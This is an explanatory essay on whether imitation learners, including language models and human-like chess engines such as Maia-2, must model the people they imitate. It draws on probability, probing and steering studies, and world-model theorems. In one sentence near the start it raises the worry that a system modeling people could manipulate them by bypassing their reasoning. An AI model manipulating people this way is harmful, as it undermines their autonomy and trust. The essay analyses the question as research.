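# When imitating humans requires modeling them, and what that modeling enables

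## When predicting a person's actions requires a model of that person

In imitation learning, a machine learning system learns a task from recordings of people doing it. The simplest form is behavioural cloning. The training data pair each situation with the action a person took, and supervised learning trains the system to output the same action in the same situation. The demonstrator is the person whose actions are recorded, such as a driver whose steering a car copies or an author whose prose a language model continues.

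Large language models start out as behavioural cloners of writers. During pretraining, a model processes an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. At each point in the text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, a task called next-token prediction. Developers then train the model further by other methods, so a finished chatbot is no longer a pure imitator.

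Does a system have to represent a person to predict what they will do next? Such a representation would be an internal state that varies with the person's skill, knowledge, beliefs or aims and that feeds into the prediction. The question matters partly because some people worry that a system with a good model of people could manipulate them, that is, influence them by exploiting or bypassing their reasoning. This worry combines the claims that imitation requires a model of the person, that some particular system contains one, and that containing one makes the system dangerous. These claims are separate, since a system might contain a model that its training never required, or contain one and be harmless. This section starts with the first claim because probability theory can settle a good part of it.

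This kind of training usually scores predictions by log loss. If the system gave probability q to the action the person then took, the loss is −log₂ q bits, which is 0 bits for a probability of 1, 1 bit for one half, and about 6.6 bits for one in a hundred. Over many cases, the average loss is lowest when the system's probabilities equal the real frequencies, so being too cautious or too confident increases it. The system can therefore reduce its loss by using any available fact about a person that shifts those frequencies.

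Some of the facts in question are mental. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use them to predict, explain or influence behaviour. Psychologists often test for it with a false-belief task, which asks what someone will do or think when they believe something that the test-taker knows to be false. In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes out, and Anne moves it to a box while she is away. The child is then asked where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. A child who answers "the basket" has predicted Sally's action from her outdated belief, while one who answers "the box" has reported where the marble is. Researchers now give written versions of the task to language models, but here too a correct answer does not reveal how the model arrived at it.

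Researchers can examine a model's internal activations with two techniques, linear probing and steering. A linear probe is a simple classifier, in effect a weighted sum, trained to predict a given fact from the activations. If it can predict a writer's age on texts it was not trained on, the activations contain information about age, though the model may not use it. With steering, researchers test whether the model uses this information by changing the activations in a chosen direction and checking whether its behaviour changes to match. Neither technique is foolproof. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) note in *General agents contain world models* that supervised methods such as probing can leave it unclear whether the recovered model is in the network, the probe, or the two jointly.

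### Author, character and user

A language model could represent several different people at once, and people often conflate them when arguing about "modeling humans." Suppose a retired nurse is halfway through writing a detective story. Her young constable is convinced that the gardener did it, but she has decided that the doctor is guilty. She pastes the draft into a chatbot and asks for an ending.

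The nurse is the author of the draft, the person whose writing a next-token predictor is trained to continue. Her nursing training affects whether the poison takes effect at a realistic speed, and her plan for the plot affects which clues she plants. The constable is a character with a false belief about the gardener, which the nurse does not share. To predict his next line, a system needs something that stands in for that belief. In the conversation with the chatbot, the nurse is also the user, and the system's internal representation of her in that role is its user model. The system has to produce the reply, so her messages affect the prediction indirectly. But in the forum posts and letters in the training data, people adjust their replies to whoever asked the question, so facts about the asker help a system predict those replies.

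Evidence that a system models one of these people is not evidence that it models another. A system could track the constable's mistake perfectly and have no estimate of who is typing.

### What it costs to ignore a hidden fact

The core argument for modeling the demonstrator takes one line of probability. Let h be the history so far (the earlier moves of a game, the preceding text), let a be the next action, and let z be a latent variable, a hidden fact that affects behaviour but does not appear in the data, such as the player's skill. Then

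p(a | h) = Σ_z p(z | h) · p(a | h, z)

The best prediction is an average of the predictions for each kind of person, weighted by the probability of each kind given the history. The history describes the situation in which the person now acts, and it is also evidence about who is acting. A system that uses it only for the situation incurs extra prediction loss (in bits) whenever the history contains further information about the person that would change the forecast.

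Half the players of a hypothetical game are novices, who blunder on any given move with probability 0.6, and half are experts, who blunder with probability 0.1. A system that doesn't distinguish between them predicts a blunder with probability 0.35 every time, and its average log loss is 0.934 bits a move. A system given each player's type would have a loss of 0.971 bits a move on novices and 0.469 on experts, an average of 0.720. Using the player's type therefore reduces the loss by 0.214 bits a move, or nearly a quarter.

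The system isn't told the player's type, but it can infer it from the moves. After one blunder, the probability that the player is a novice rises from 0.5 to 0.3/0.35, or about 0.86. The predicted probability of a blunder on the next move is then 0.86 × 0.6 + 0.14 × 0.1, or about 0.53, which is half again as high as the 0.35 predicted before the first blunder.

| Moves seen so far | Chance that the player is a novice | Chance that the next move is a blunder |
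|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| One blunder | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| One sound move | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Ten moves, two blunders | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Ten moves, three blunders | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Ten moves, four blunders | 0.91 | 0.55 |

A system that updates in this way still has a loss of 0.934 bits on the first move, when it has no earlier moves to learn from. Its loss averages 0.880 bits on the second move and falls toward 0.720 bits per move over a long game. The score alone creates the pressure to assess the player, so no one had to instruct the system to do it.

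A good imitator need not reason about the minds of the people it copies, as the same example shows. Each blunder multiplies the odds that the player is a novice by 6 (0.6 divided by 0.1), and each sound move multiplies them by 4/9 (0.4 divided by 0.9). The order of the moves makes no difference, so a system could keep running counts of blunders and total moves and look up the forecast in a table. Its predictions, and therefore its loss, would equal those of a system that reasoned explicitly about what sort of player it faced. Achieving low log loss requires only a summary of the past that is good enough for prediction, which either a theory of mind or a tally can provide.

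A probe would not separate the two either. The logarithm of the odds is a weighted sum of the two counts, which a linear probe can compute, so a researcher who probed the tallying system for "skill" would find it as accurately as the moves allow. In a world this simple, skill may amount to no more than a count of blunders with the right table attached. The difference appears only when skill has more than one consequence. If novices also fall for a particular trap and resign too late, a single internal quantity used in all of these forecasts starts to count as a model of skill, whereas a separate tally for each kind of error does not.

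One problem is that the equation above is an identity. It holds for any z, even an irrelevant one such as the player's shoe size, and it describes the right answer but not how to reach it. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) makes the corresponding point about imitation learning in general. It compares direct behavioural cloning with imitators that also predict how the scene will unfold, and concludes that the two divide up the problem differently inside but, with unlimited capacity, can reach the same outward policies and aim at the same target. With limited data, the internal division may still matter, because a system that has learned the right intermediate quantities can need fewer examples.

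Researchers usually require more than prediction from a world model (an internal model of an environment that a system can use to predict the effects of its actions). According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), a useful world model must predict how things change under intervention, as well as which observations tend to occur together. This is a demanding standard for a model of a person. A blunder count forecasts a player's next move as he is now, but not how he would play after a month of lessons, or if someone told him that his opponent was bluffing. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) gives a formal reason to expect this gap: a compact representation learned from recorded behaviour may capture only the behaviour that took place in that environment, and leave out what would have followed from other actions.

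### When nothing needs to be inferred

The pressure to infer facts about the demonstrator vanishes under several conditions, and each corresponds to some part of the derivation.

The demonstrators may be alike. If every player blunders with probability 0.35, the forecast inside the sum is the same for every z, so knowing which player is moving doesn't improve it. The loss is still 0.934 bits a move, but all of it is now irreducible. Knowing how people differ also doesn't help if the differences have no effect on the recorded actions. For example, two typists with opposite politics who copy out the same document are indistinguishable in the data.

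The relevant facts may also be visible. If each game begins with a line that states the player's type, the system can read the type there and has a loss of 0.720 bits from the first move. It still has to carry the label forward and connect it with the right forecast, so in one sense it represents the player, but it infers nothing. Many real imitators are partly in this position, such as chess programs that receive the players' ratings as input.

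The history may also reveal nothing about a player's type. A system that sees only one move from each player stays in the first row of the table. The types still differ, and knowing a player's type would improve predictions by 0.214 bits a move, but the system never gathers enough evidence to infer it. Text is rarely like this, since a single paragraph usually reveals something about its writer's education, native language and opinions.

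Finally, the system may be too small, or trained too briefly, to use the available information. A predictor with no memory beyond the current move cannot keep a count of blunders. One with a little memory has to use it where it improves prediction the most, and a count of blunders competes with everything else that helps, including spelling and grammar when the data is text. The argument establishes that a better predictor would use the information, but leaves open whether any particular predictor is good enough to do so.

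### Language models as models of agents

Human text does not meet the first three conditions. Its writers differ enormously, they seldom state their beliefs and aims at the outset, and their writing reveals much about them. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) similarly suggests, in general terms, that next-token prediction on sufficiently diverse data may implicitly learn a mixture of predictive models, although plausible sequences do not guarantee accurate dynamics. In the best-known application of the idea to writers, *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), the computer scientist Jacob Andreas argues that language models are models of agents "in a specific, narrow sense".

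He makes two claims. The first is that current models, while predicting the next word, sometimes infer approximate and partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the agent who produced the text, and of other agents mentioned in it. The second is that these representations then cause the model's output, just as a person's state of mind causes what the person writes. In the terms used above, these agents are the author and the characters. He does not treat the user as a separate case.

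The claims are based on a picture in which text comes from a population of agents with various beliefs B and desires D. An agent forms an intention I to communicate something, consistent with B and D, and then produces an utterance U to carry it out. The training data contain only U, but inferring the latent B, D and I helps a model predict U well, just as inferring skill helped the system in the game. Andreas's example is a text that begins with the claim that rutabagas are sentient. To continue it with the best evidence for this rare, false belief, a model needs some idea of what else a person who held it would believe.

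To demonstrate the mechanism, Andreas built a toy encyclopedia written by equal numbers of three types of author. A-authors believe one set of propositions, B-authors believe another, and O-authors believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article is a string of ten propositions that one author believes, and it is not labeled with the author's type. Andreas trained a small recurrent network (an LSTM, an older design than the transformers behind current models) on 10,000 of these articles. Although the encyclopedia as a whole is incoherent, most of the articles the network generated were coherent. Of these generated articles, 31% fitted an A-author, 33% fitted a B-author, and the remaining 36% fitted only an O-author. A linear probe on the network's state at the fifth token identified the author's type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average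 state for A-articles, 89% of its output was A-type and the rest was O-type.

The network's 98% is about as high as any reader could score, if the two sets of propositions are equally large and do not overlap. An O-author's first five statements will all come from the same set one time in sixteen, and no reader could then tell the O-author from an A- or B-author. Even perfect inference would therefore score just under 98%. The network had apparently extracted all the information available, but there was little to extract. Two switches would be enough to track it, one that flips at the first A-proposition and another at the first B-proposition. The experiment is good evidence that prediction alone can produce a representation of the author, and that the representation can control the output. It cannot show how much the representation resembles a mind, because the authors in the experiment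 are too simple to have much of a mind.

For real text, Andreas relies on a 2017 experiment by Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever, who trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without the star ratings. A single unit in the network tracked whether a review was favourable, with 92% accuracy on film reviews. When they fixed that unit at a high or low value, the network generated positive or negative reviews. Andreas reads this as a representation of what the reviewer intended to convey, though a unit that only kept a running tally of kind and unkind words would look much the same.

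A study by Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Andreas comes closer to showing that language models represent beliefs. Linear probes recovered the states of objects in adventure games and simple laboratory protocols with up to 97% accuracy, including states that the text only implied. When the researchers edited the representation of a beaker from full to empty, the model stopped producing instructions to pour it out. The edit clearly steered the model, but the representation could have been of the beaker itself or of someone's beliefs about it, because the two rarely differ in such texts. The false-belief task is designed to distinguish these possibilities by giving a person a belief that doesn't match the actual state of the world.

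Andreas's evidence on desires is behavioural. On TruthfulQA, which consists of questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong, a model answered truthfully about 38% of the time with an ordinary prompt. The rate rose to 58% with a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and fell below 20% with a prompt full of conspiracy theories, although neither prompt contained any facts relevant to the questions. The model evidently imitated whoever seemed to be writing. This fits Andreas's account, but it is weaker evidence about internal representations than the other experiments because no one looked at the activations.

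Andreas attributes beliefs only to the particular agents a language model represents in context. The model as a whole, he writes, has no belief about a disputed proposition. The experiments cover only narrow parts of an agent's state, all in English. He also lists reasons why inference might fail: learning latent variables without labels often produces wrong values, a person's full state does not fit in a few thousand tokens, and a network of fixed depth cannot in general carry out the open-ended search that planning may require. His example of a failure is text from a 2022 GPT-3 model, in which the narrator had never eaten grilled cheese before her mother died but, two sentences later, says her mother always made it for her when she was a child. Models have since become far more consistent in this way, and their context windows are much longer. These improvements remove some of the obstacles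 he named but do not show what kind of summary newer models use.

### Is predicting a person harder than being one?

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, disputes the idea that a system trained to imitate human text must level off at human intelligence. He argues that no law limits a predictor to the intelligence of whatever it predicts. His simplest example involves no psychology. Some lists on the internet give the output of a cryptographic hash function followed by the input that produced it. Anyone can write such a list by choosing the input first, but to predict the input from the output, a system has to break the function.

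Yudkowsky argued that predicting people can also be harder than being them. A predictor has to anticipate which error a person will make, while the person only has to make it. A writer may spend hours on a passage that the model has to predict one token at a time. In his most extreme example, someone makes up nonsense words on the spot, and an imaginary mind that has read the speaker's entire social media history gives the next one, "mongo", a probability of 20%. Such a mind could play the speaker convincingly without being limited to the speaker's abilities. Yudkowsky concluded that the training task of GPT models is harder than being an actual human, and that it would be surprising if these models came to think as humans do.

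Of two comments on the post that bear on modeling people, the more critical is by Jan Kulveit, who works on boundedly rational agents and argues that parts of the post's reasoning are wrong. (Some copies of the discussion omit the commenters' names, but the comment appears on Kulveit's Effective Altruism Forum user page.) Kulveit agrees that next-token prediction has no ceiling at human level, but denies that this makes it harder than the task humans face. He argues that brains also predict, and that predicting the signals that reach a human retina is just as unlimited. In his view, people and language models differ in the data they predict and the resources they have, and the question for any system with finite resources is where to use them.

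His point, applied to human error, is that systematic errors are often easiest to predict by running the process that produces them, while random errors are hardly worth the effort. Log loss supports this. If "mongo" would otherwise have had one chance in a million, the 20% forecast saves nearly 18 bits, a huge amount for one word. But nonsense words are rare, so the average saving across the whole training set would be small, and predicting them would require immense machinery.

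Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, had replied to Yudkowsky the day before. He agreed that we should expect such models to become much smarter than people in the limit. He then asked whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict a person's words, or does that thinking by predicting them, which the loss function doesn't determine. A model might predict the outcome of a news story directly. Or it might generate the steps of a person reasoning about the story and reach the outcome that way, because those steps work for the model for the same reason they work for the person. Christiano also doubted that the difficulty of perfect performance means much for a system that is nowhere near it. In a game of rock-paper-scissors where you see your opponent's move beforehand in encrypted form, you would have to break the encryption to play perfectly, but you could win a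 third of the time without breaking it.

These replies add a possibility that the blunder example left out. Instead of using a tally or a theory of the person, a system may have copied the person's procedure. For example, a network that has learned to do long division the way schoolchildren do, including their usual slip in carrying, will predict that slip without representing a child or what the child has misunderstood.

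A later reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objected that the post argues for the modest thesis that GPTs are trained on a prediction task, but announces the bold one that they are predictors and not imitators or simulators. The reviewer considers the bold thesis still up for debate and says the body of the post hardly addresses it. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes the same distinction by comparing language models with people. A person predicts sense data at the same level of description at which a language model predicts tokens, and few people think that this settles what a person is. Yudkowsky's argument does establish that the training signal never stops favouring better knowledge of the people behind the text, but not how much of that knowledge a given model has acquired or in what form.

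### What the theorems cover

The good regulator theorem of 1970, which one commenter raised in the LessWrong discussion of Yudkowsky's post, does not prove that a sufficiently good imitator contains a model of its demonstrator. The theorem is often summarised as the claim that anything that controls a system must be a model of it. But Richens and colleagues explain that it shows only that, under strong assumptions, a regulator that minimises the entropy of its environment follows a deterministic policy. That policy may take the same action in every state, which would make it a poor model of the system.

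Richens and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, prove something stronger. Their agent acts in an environment with finitely many states, all of which it can observe, and any of which it can reach from any other. It receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. Goals can be sequences of sub-goals, up to some maximum depth n, or a choice between such sequences. The agent need not be perfect, but for every goal up to that depth its chance of success has to be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable, where δ is its failure rate. The theorem states that anyone who can query such an agent can work out the environment's transition probabilities, meaning the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

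√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If a transition has probability one half and the agent always performs optimally, goals of depth 51 determine that probability to within 0.1. Determining it to within 0.01 requires a depth of about 5,000.

In the proof, a researcher gives the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two mutually exclusive ways, and observes which one it pursues. A competent agent pursues the one it is more likely to achieve, so each choice shows which probability is higher, and with enough choices the researcher can work out the probabilities. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, this method produced a good model of the environment even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as their average performance was good.

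None of this applies to an imitator as such. A behavioural cloner receives no goal and is scored on whether it does what the demonstrator did, including the mistakes. A perfect imitator of the novices in the game above would play far below the competence the theorem assumes. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) likewise describes all the results in this family as treating the agent as a mapping from a known task to a policy, then varying the task to infer the world model. Richens and colleagues also prove that the policy of a myopic agent, one that is optimal only for goals it must reach in a single step, need not determine the transition probabilities at all.

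The theorem applies regardless of how the agent was trained, so it could cover imitators. An imitator of highly competent people, given its goals in a prompt, might perform well enough over enough goals to satisfy the condition, and it would then contain a world model. But this is a model of the environment, and it includes people's beliefs only if they are part of the environment's state. The original version also assumes that the agent observes that state in full, which is hardly possible for another person's beliefs. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) removes this assumption and extends the result to agents that randomise, though the model one can extract from a randomising agent is less accurate. Even then, the theorem shows only that the policy encodes a model. The paper states explicitly that this does not establish that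 the agent uses the model, for planning or for anything else.

Three of the same researchers, with Alexis Bellot as lead author, have also looked at the problem from the observer's side. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how much an observer can learn about an agent's beliefs by watching what it does. They make generous assumptions: the agent acts on a causal model of the world, it chooses what it expects to be best by that model, and its expectations about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where the observer watches it. (They call this last property grounding.)

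Even then, an observer may be unable to tell what the agent believes. In the paper's main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure, high or not, also affects the outcome. Two causal models of this situation agree on every probability the observer could measure. Both give treatment 1 a 0.6 probability of success and treatment 0 a 0.4 probability, so an agent would choose treatment 1 whichever model it believed. The models disagree about what would happen if a second drug fixed every patient's blood pressure at one value. Under the first model, treatment 1 would then succeed with probability 0.8 and treatment 0 with probability 0.2. Under the second, the probabilities would be 0.4 for treatment 1 and 0.8 for treatment 0. An agent that believed the first model would therefore stay with treatment 1, while an agent that believed the second would switch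 to treatment 0. An observer could not have told these agents apart from their past behavior.

Several of the paper's theorems generalise the example. One gives the exact condition under which an observer can rule out at least one decision after such an intervention. Another shows that if the agent learns only that some part of the environment has changed, and not how, the observer can't rule out any decisions. An observer can use the agent's behaviour to put some limits on how much harm the agent believes its decisions cause, but can never determine from it whether the agent believes they are fair, meaning that the outcome would have been the same had the person belonged to another group.

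Bellot and colleagues treat AI systems as the agents and people as the observers, but their mathematics does not depend on what the agent is made of. In imitation learning, the imitator is the observer and the person is the agent whose beliefs are in question. If two sets of beliefs would have led the demonstrator to act identically throughout the training data, they give the same log loss, so an imitator that has settled on the wrong set will score perfectly until circumstances change. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* finds a related limit on what demonstrations can teach about the world: they do not identify the effects of actions that no demonstrator took, and they may not identify the effects of actions that were taken if a hidden factor influences both the action and its outcome.

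Bellot and colleagues prove that their bounds tighten when the observer has seen the agent in several environments, each with a different intervention. Human text shows people in an unusually wide range of conditions and often includes their own explanations of their actions. An imitator trained on it has far more evidence than one that sees only moves in a game, and a simple tally of past actions will cover correspondingly less of what it has to predict.

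## Chess models that imitate players of different strength

Chess is a real counterpart to the previous section's hypothetical game, which had two kinds of player and one kind of mistake, and researchers can measure most of what that example had to stipulate. The Elo rating measures a player's skill. It rises when the player wins and falls when they lose, by an amount that depends on the opponent's rating. Beginners are rated near 500 and top professionals near 3000, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about three-quarters of the time. Chess engines, which play far better than any human, can grade each move by how much it lowers the player's chance of winning. In most of the studies below, a blunder is a move that lowers that chance by at least 10 percentage points, which in an even position is slightly more than the value of a pawn. The website Lichess publishes billions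 of its players' games, including their ratings and mistakes.

A player's moves also indicate the player's rating. *Accelerating Skill Assessment in Chess* (2026) describes earlier systems that estimated a player's rating from the moves of a single game.

Knowing a player's rating, in turn, helps to predict their moves. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a set of nine networks, each trained to predict the moves of players in one rating band. In a later comparison, the network for players rated about 1100 predicted 51.5% of the moves of players below 1600, but only 45.9% of the moves of players above 2000. The network for players rated about 1900 predicted 48.5% and 53.2%, respectively. The engine Stockfish matched only 36% to 45% of human moves, even when the researchers limited how far ahead it could look, so weakening an engine this way does not imitate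 weaker players well.

### Inferring a rating that nobody supplied

Each Maia network learned from players of known strength. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained small language models without player ratings. The models learned only to predict the next character in 16 million Lichess games written as text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and received no rules or picture of the board. The larger one, with 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against Stockfish's weakest setting, which plays at a rating of roughly 1300.

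Karvonen then trained a linear probe to predict White's rating from the model's activations between turns 25 and 35. Its average error was 150 points, but most of the players were rated between 1550 and 1900, so even a guess near the middle of that range would usually be close. The same kind of probe, applied to a network with random weights, had an average error of 215 points.

He therefore set a task with more distance between the answers: is the player below 1550 or above 2050? The probe was right 90.5% of the time on the trained model and 69.3% of the time on the random one. A random network still transforms its input in a consistent way, so some information about the moves survives for a probe to pick up. Training accounts for the other 21 points. (The probes on random networks also became more accurate in deeper layers, which Karvonen found odd and did not explain.)

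A running count of blunders could produce the same probe result, so steering is the more informative test. Karvonen averaged the model's activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players. He then added this "skill vector" to the model's activations, or subtracted it, while the model played 5,000 games against Stockfish's weakest setting.

| Start of the game | No change | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
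|---|---|---|---|
| Normal position | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The fall to 11.9% is the weaker evidence, since almost any damage to a network makes it play worse, although the altered model still made legal moves more than 98% of the time. The rise from 16.7% to 43.2% is much harder to explain without a representation of skill. Twenty random moves look like the play of very weak players, and a good predictor should expect such players to keep playing badly. Karvonen checked this with his two-way probe, which classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skill. The model apparently played badly in these games partly because it was imitating the weak players that the random moves suggested, and adding the vector restored some of the ability it already had.

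The vector came from the middle of the game but improved or worsened play at every stage. This suggests a model of skill, in the sense used in the previous section, rather than a set of separate tallies.

### Supplying the rating

*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced Maia's nine networks with one, which takes as input the current position and the rating bands of both players. There are 11 bands, from below 1100 to 2000 and above. The network does not need to infer a player's strength because the bands supply it. Without them it would have almost nothing to infer strength from, since it does not receive the earlier moves. Maia-2 predicted 53.3% of human moves, against 51.4% for the best of the older networks. Perfect accuracy is impossible because the same person does not always play the same move in the same position.

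In the same position, changing the mover's rating changed the predicted move up to 22% of the time, while changing the opponent's rating did so at most 6% of the time. The predicted blunder rate fell smoothly as the mover's rating rose.

*Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) introduces Allie, a model that uses the players' ratings and the moves so far to predict the next move, how long a person would think about it, and when a person would resign. One version of Allie also looks ahead, and does so for longer in positions where it predicts that a person would think for longer. Its playing strength differed from that of its human opponents by only 49 Elo points on average, across opponents rated from 1000 to 2600.

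### What the model retains when it plays badly

Suppose Maia-2, with the rating set below 1100, leaves a knight where the opponent can capture it without losing anything in return. The network may fail to represent the threat at this setting, or it may represent the threat and predict the blunder anyway. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) investigates which happens.

They first collected about 1.15 million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest setting but plays the engine's best move from some higher setting upward. Then they defined 172 chess concepts, all yes-or-no facts that a program can compute from the board. Most concern threats to particular squares, such as whether the piece on e4 has more attackers than defenders. Others cover forks, pins, king safety and the arrangement of the pieces. These concepts matter to the mistakes, since in 93.6% of the positions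 the high-rated move dealt with at least one that the low-rated move did not.

The weak settings appear to retain this information, because probes for it did no worse there. Jiao and colleagues trained a separate probe for each concept and rating band at two points in the network. Average accuracy was 96.0% at one point and 95.9% at the other. For a typical concept, the standard deviation of accuracy across the 11 bands was only 0.57 percentage points. Probes trained at the highest setting were still about 93% accurate at the lowest, so the network encodes the facts in nearly the same form across settings.

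The design of Maia-2 makes this result less surprising. One part of the network processes the board before the rating enters. The rating then adjusts how later layers combine the board features, and those layers add to the existing information instead of replacing it. The network would lose information about the threat to the knight only if it learned to erase it, which its training did little to encourage.

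The next experiment tested whether the retained information was enough to produce better moves. The researchers froze everything except the network's output layer, which holds 8.2% of the parameters and turns the final activations into scores for each move. For each of the 71 concepts with enough suitable positions, they retrained a copy of this layer to choose the best move. Accuracy on new positions rose from 14.4% to 82.8% in the band below 1200, but only from 89.4% to 91.2% in the highest band they reported, 1800 to 1999. Retraining therefore closed most of the gap between the weak and strong settings.

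An output layer of this kind computes weighted sums, so it can only use information already in the frozen activations. To test whether the new layers had learned something specific to the low-rated activations, the researchers trained another set on activations from the highest setting alone. These layers still reached 80.0% accuracy in the lowest band.

The 82.8% applies only to a narrow selection of positions. The researchers trained and tested each copy of the output layer on positions where the best move deals with one particular fact and the low-rated move ignores it, so a copy trained on threats to e4 could learn to treat a threat to e4 as decisive. On positions chosen for other concepts, the copies did worse on average than the original layer in every band but the lowest. The experiment shows that the information needed for a good move is present at the novice setting, but not that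 the network had found the best move there and suppressed it.

A gentler intervention that left the output layer unchanged closed part of the gap. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features, and amplified the features most closely associated with the relevant concept. Accuracy in the lowest band rose to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% when they amplified random features. The concept probes' accuracy changed by less than one point on average.

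### Imitating errors without sharing ignorance

A novice who leaves a knight hanging has usually not noticed the threat. Maia-2 can predict the same move while its activations represent the threat, much as a teacher can predict a pupil's wrong answer without believing it. The training loss does not penalise the network for representing information the player lacked.

Keeping information about threats also helps the network predict moves. The same weights have to predict players of every strength, so the network needs to detect threats to predict the better ones. Threats matter even for predicting novices, who notice some kinds more often than others. The previous section raised the possibility that an imitator copies a person's procedure, including its mistakes. Maia-2 seems to predict these blunders differently, since a novice who has overlooked a threat is not using information about it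 to choose a move.

In the network Jiao and colleagues study, the rating acts on the middle of the network, while every setting shares one output layer. Retraining that layer shows that stronger decisions are recoverable, but it does not show where the original network adapts its play to the rating. Jiao and colleagues do not claim that the rating changes only how the network uses the same information. Their concepts describe the current board and leave out planning several moves ahead and long-term judgment. They also do not claim that language models asked to act like beginners work in the same way.

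The restriction to simple facts matters because Tang and colleagues had found a different pattern for Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position, which depends on many features at once. Their probes of Maia-2 recovered this evaluation better at higher ratings, while their accuracy on simple facts, such as whether a player still has both bishops, did not change with rating. A model imitating a novice may therefore reproduce some of a real novice's poor judgment about who is winning, even though it still encodes which pieces are under attack.

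Evidence from a newer model also suggests that more than the last step changes with rating. *Chessformer* (2026) introduced Maia-3, which *Matilda* (2026) calls the most accurate predictor of human moves so far. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied an eight-layer version of Maia-3 at ratings from 700 to 2500. He removed each of its 128 attention heads, which move information between squares of the board, one at a time and measured how much each removal changed the score of a given move.

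As the rating rose, the heads that mattered most were deeper in the network. Their average depth increased by 0.88 layers for knight forks that attack the king and queen together, and by a little over half a layer for forks by other pieces. One head in an early layer contributed about the same amount at every rating, while two deeper heads contributed four to eight times as much at the highest rating as at the lowest. The shift also appeared, more weakly, for blunders that became less likely as the rating rose, so it was not a by-product of growing confidence in good moves.

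This fits the idea that at a higher rating the model does extra computation to choose a move, on top of basic facts available at every setting. But removing a head measures its influence on the move, and a head could compute something at a low rating that the rest of the network does not use. Litman notes that stronger human players plan further ahead, but depth in a network is not the same as planning, and in his data the shift was no larger for checkmates in three moves than for checkmates in one.

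### Learning from demonstrators of mixed ability

Maia-2 reproduces the differences between players. Other researchers have wanted to get rid of them, and to learn one good policy from people who vary in skill. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, did this with data that record who gave each demonstration but not how good they are. Their method assumes that there is a best policy π* and that demonstrator i follows it only part of the time, choosing at random otherwise:

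π_i(a | s) = ρ_i(s) · π*(a | s) + (1 − ρ_i(s)) / |A|

Here s is the situation, a is an action, |A| is the number of available actions, and ρ_i(s) is demonstrator i's expertise in that situation, between 0 and 1. If one of four actions is clearly best, a demonstrator with expertise 0.6 takes it 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The method estimates the policy and everyone's expertise together by finding the values that make the recorded actions most probable. A demonstrator who often departs from the shared policy gets a low expertise estimate, so their odd choices affect the policy less.

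In simple simulated worlds, this could beat the best demonstrator. In one test, three artificial demonstrators were each expert at one of three tasks and acted almost randomly on the other two. The best of them earned an average reward of 0.44, and the learned policy earned 0.70. The advantage depended on how specialised the demonstrators were. When each also acted well half the time outside its speciality, the best one earned 0.90 and the learned policy earned 0.86.

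Chess was a much harder test. The researchers used endgames with only kings and pawns, and divided the players into five groups by rating without giving the method the ratings. Its expertise estimates rose with rating, from 0.921 for the weakest group to 0.933 for the strongest, though the top two groups were almost tied. The resulting policy improved on ordinary behavioural cloning, but the researchers had not expected it to play well and did not claim that it did. The formula represents how often a weak player makes mistakes but not which ones, so it would be a poor way to imitate such a player. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), a recent successor, also estimates expertise without labels for skill or for the quality of individual actions, but adds a number of queries to humans. Its estimates for low-skilled demonstrators became less accurate when there were fewer demonstrators to compare.

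A model can outplay the players it learned from without any estimate of who is good. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained language models on Lichess games, again without showing them ratings, and excluded all players above a chosen rating limit. Models trained only on players rated up to 1000 or 1300 played at about 1500, but only at a low "temperature", which makes a model choose its most probable move nearly every time instead of sampling moves in proportion to their probabilities.

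The explanation is that always taking the most probable move works like a majority vote among the players. Suppose each player finds the best move in some position 40% of the time, and their mistakes are spread evenly over six other moves. A model that samples moves at these frequencies also finds the best move 40% of the time, but one that always takes the most probable move finds it every time. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the players face the same positions and contribute equally to the data, a model that samples at the original frequencies cannot beat the best player, because its performance is an average over all of them.

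The vote fails when many players make the same mistake. If half of them fall for one trap, the low-temperature model makes that mistake every time. The model trained only on games by players rated up to 1500 did not play better than they did, and the researchers suggest that its training games had too little variety. In positions common enough to compare, those players did choose less varied moves than the weaker groups.

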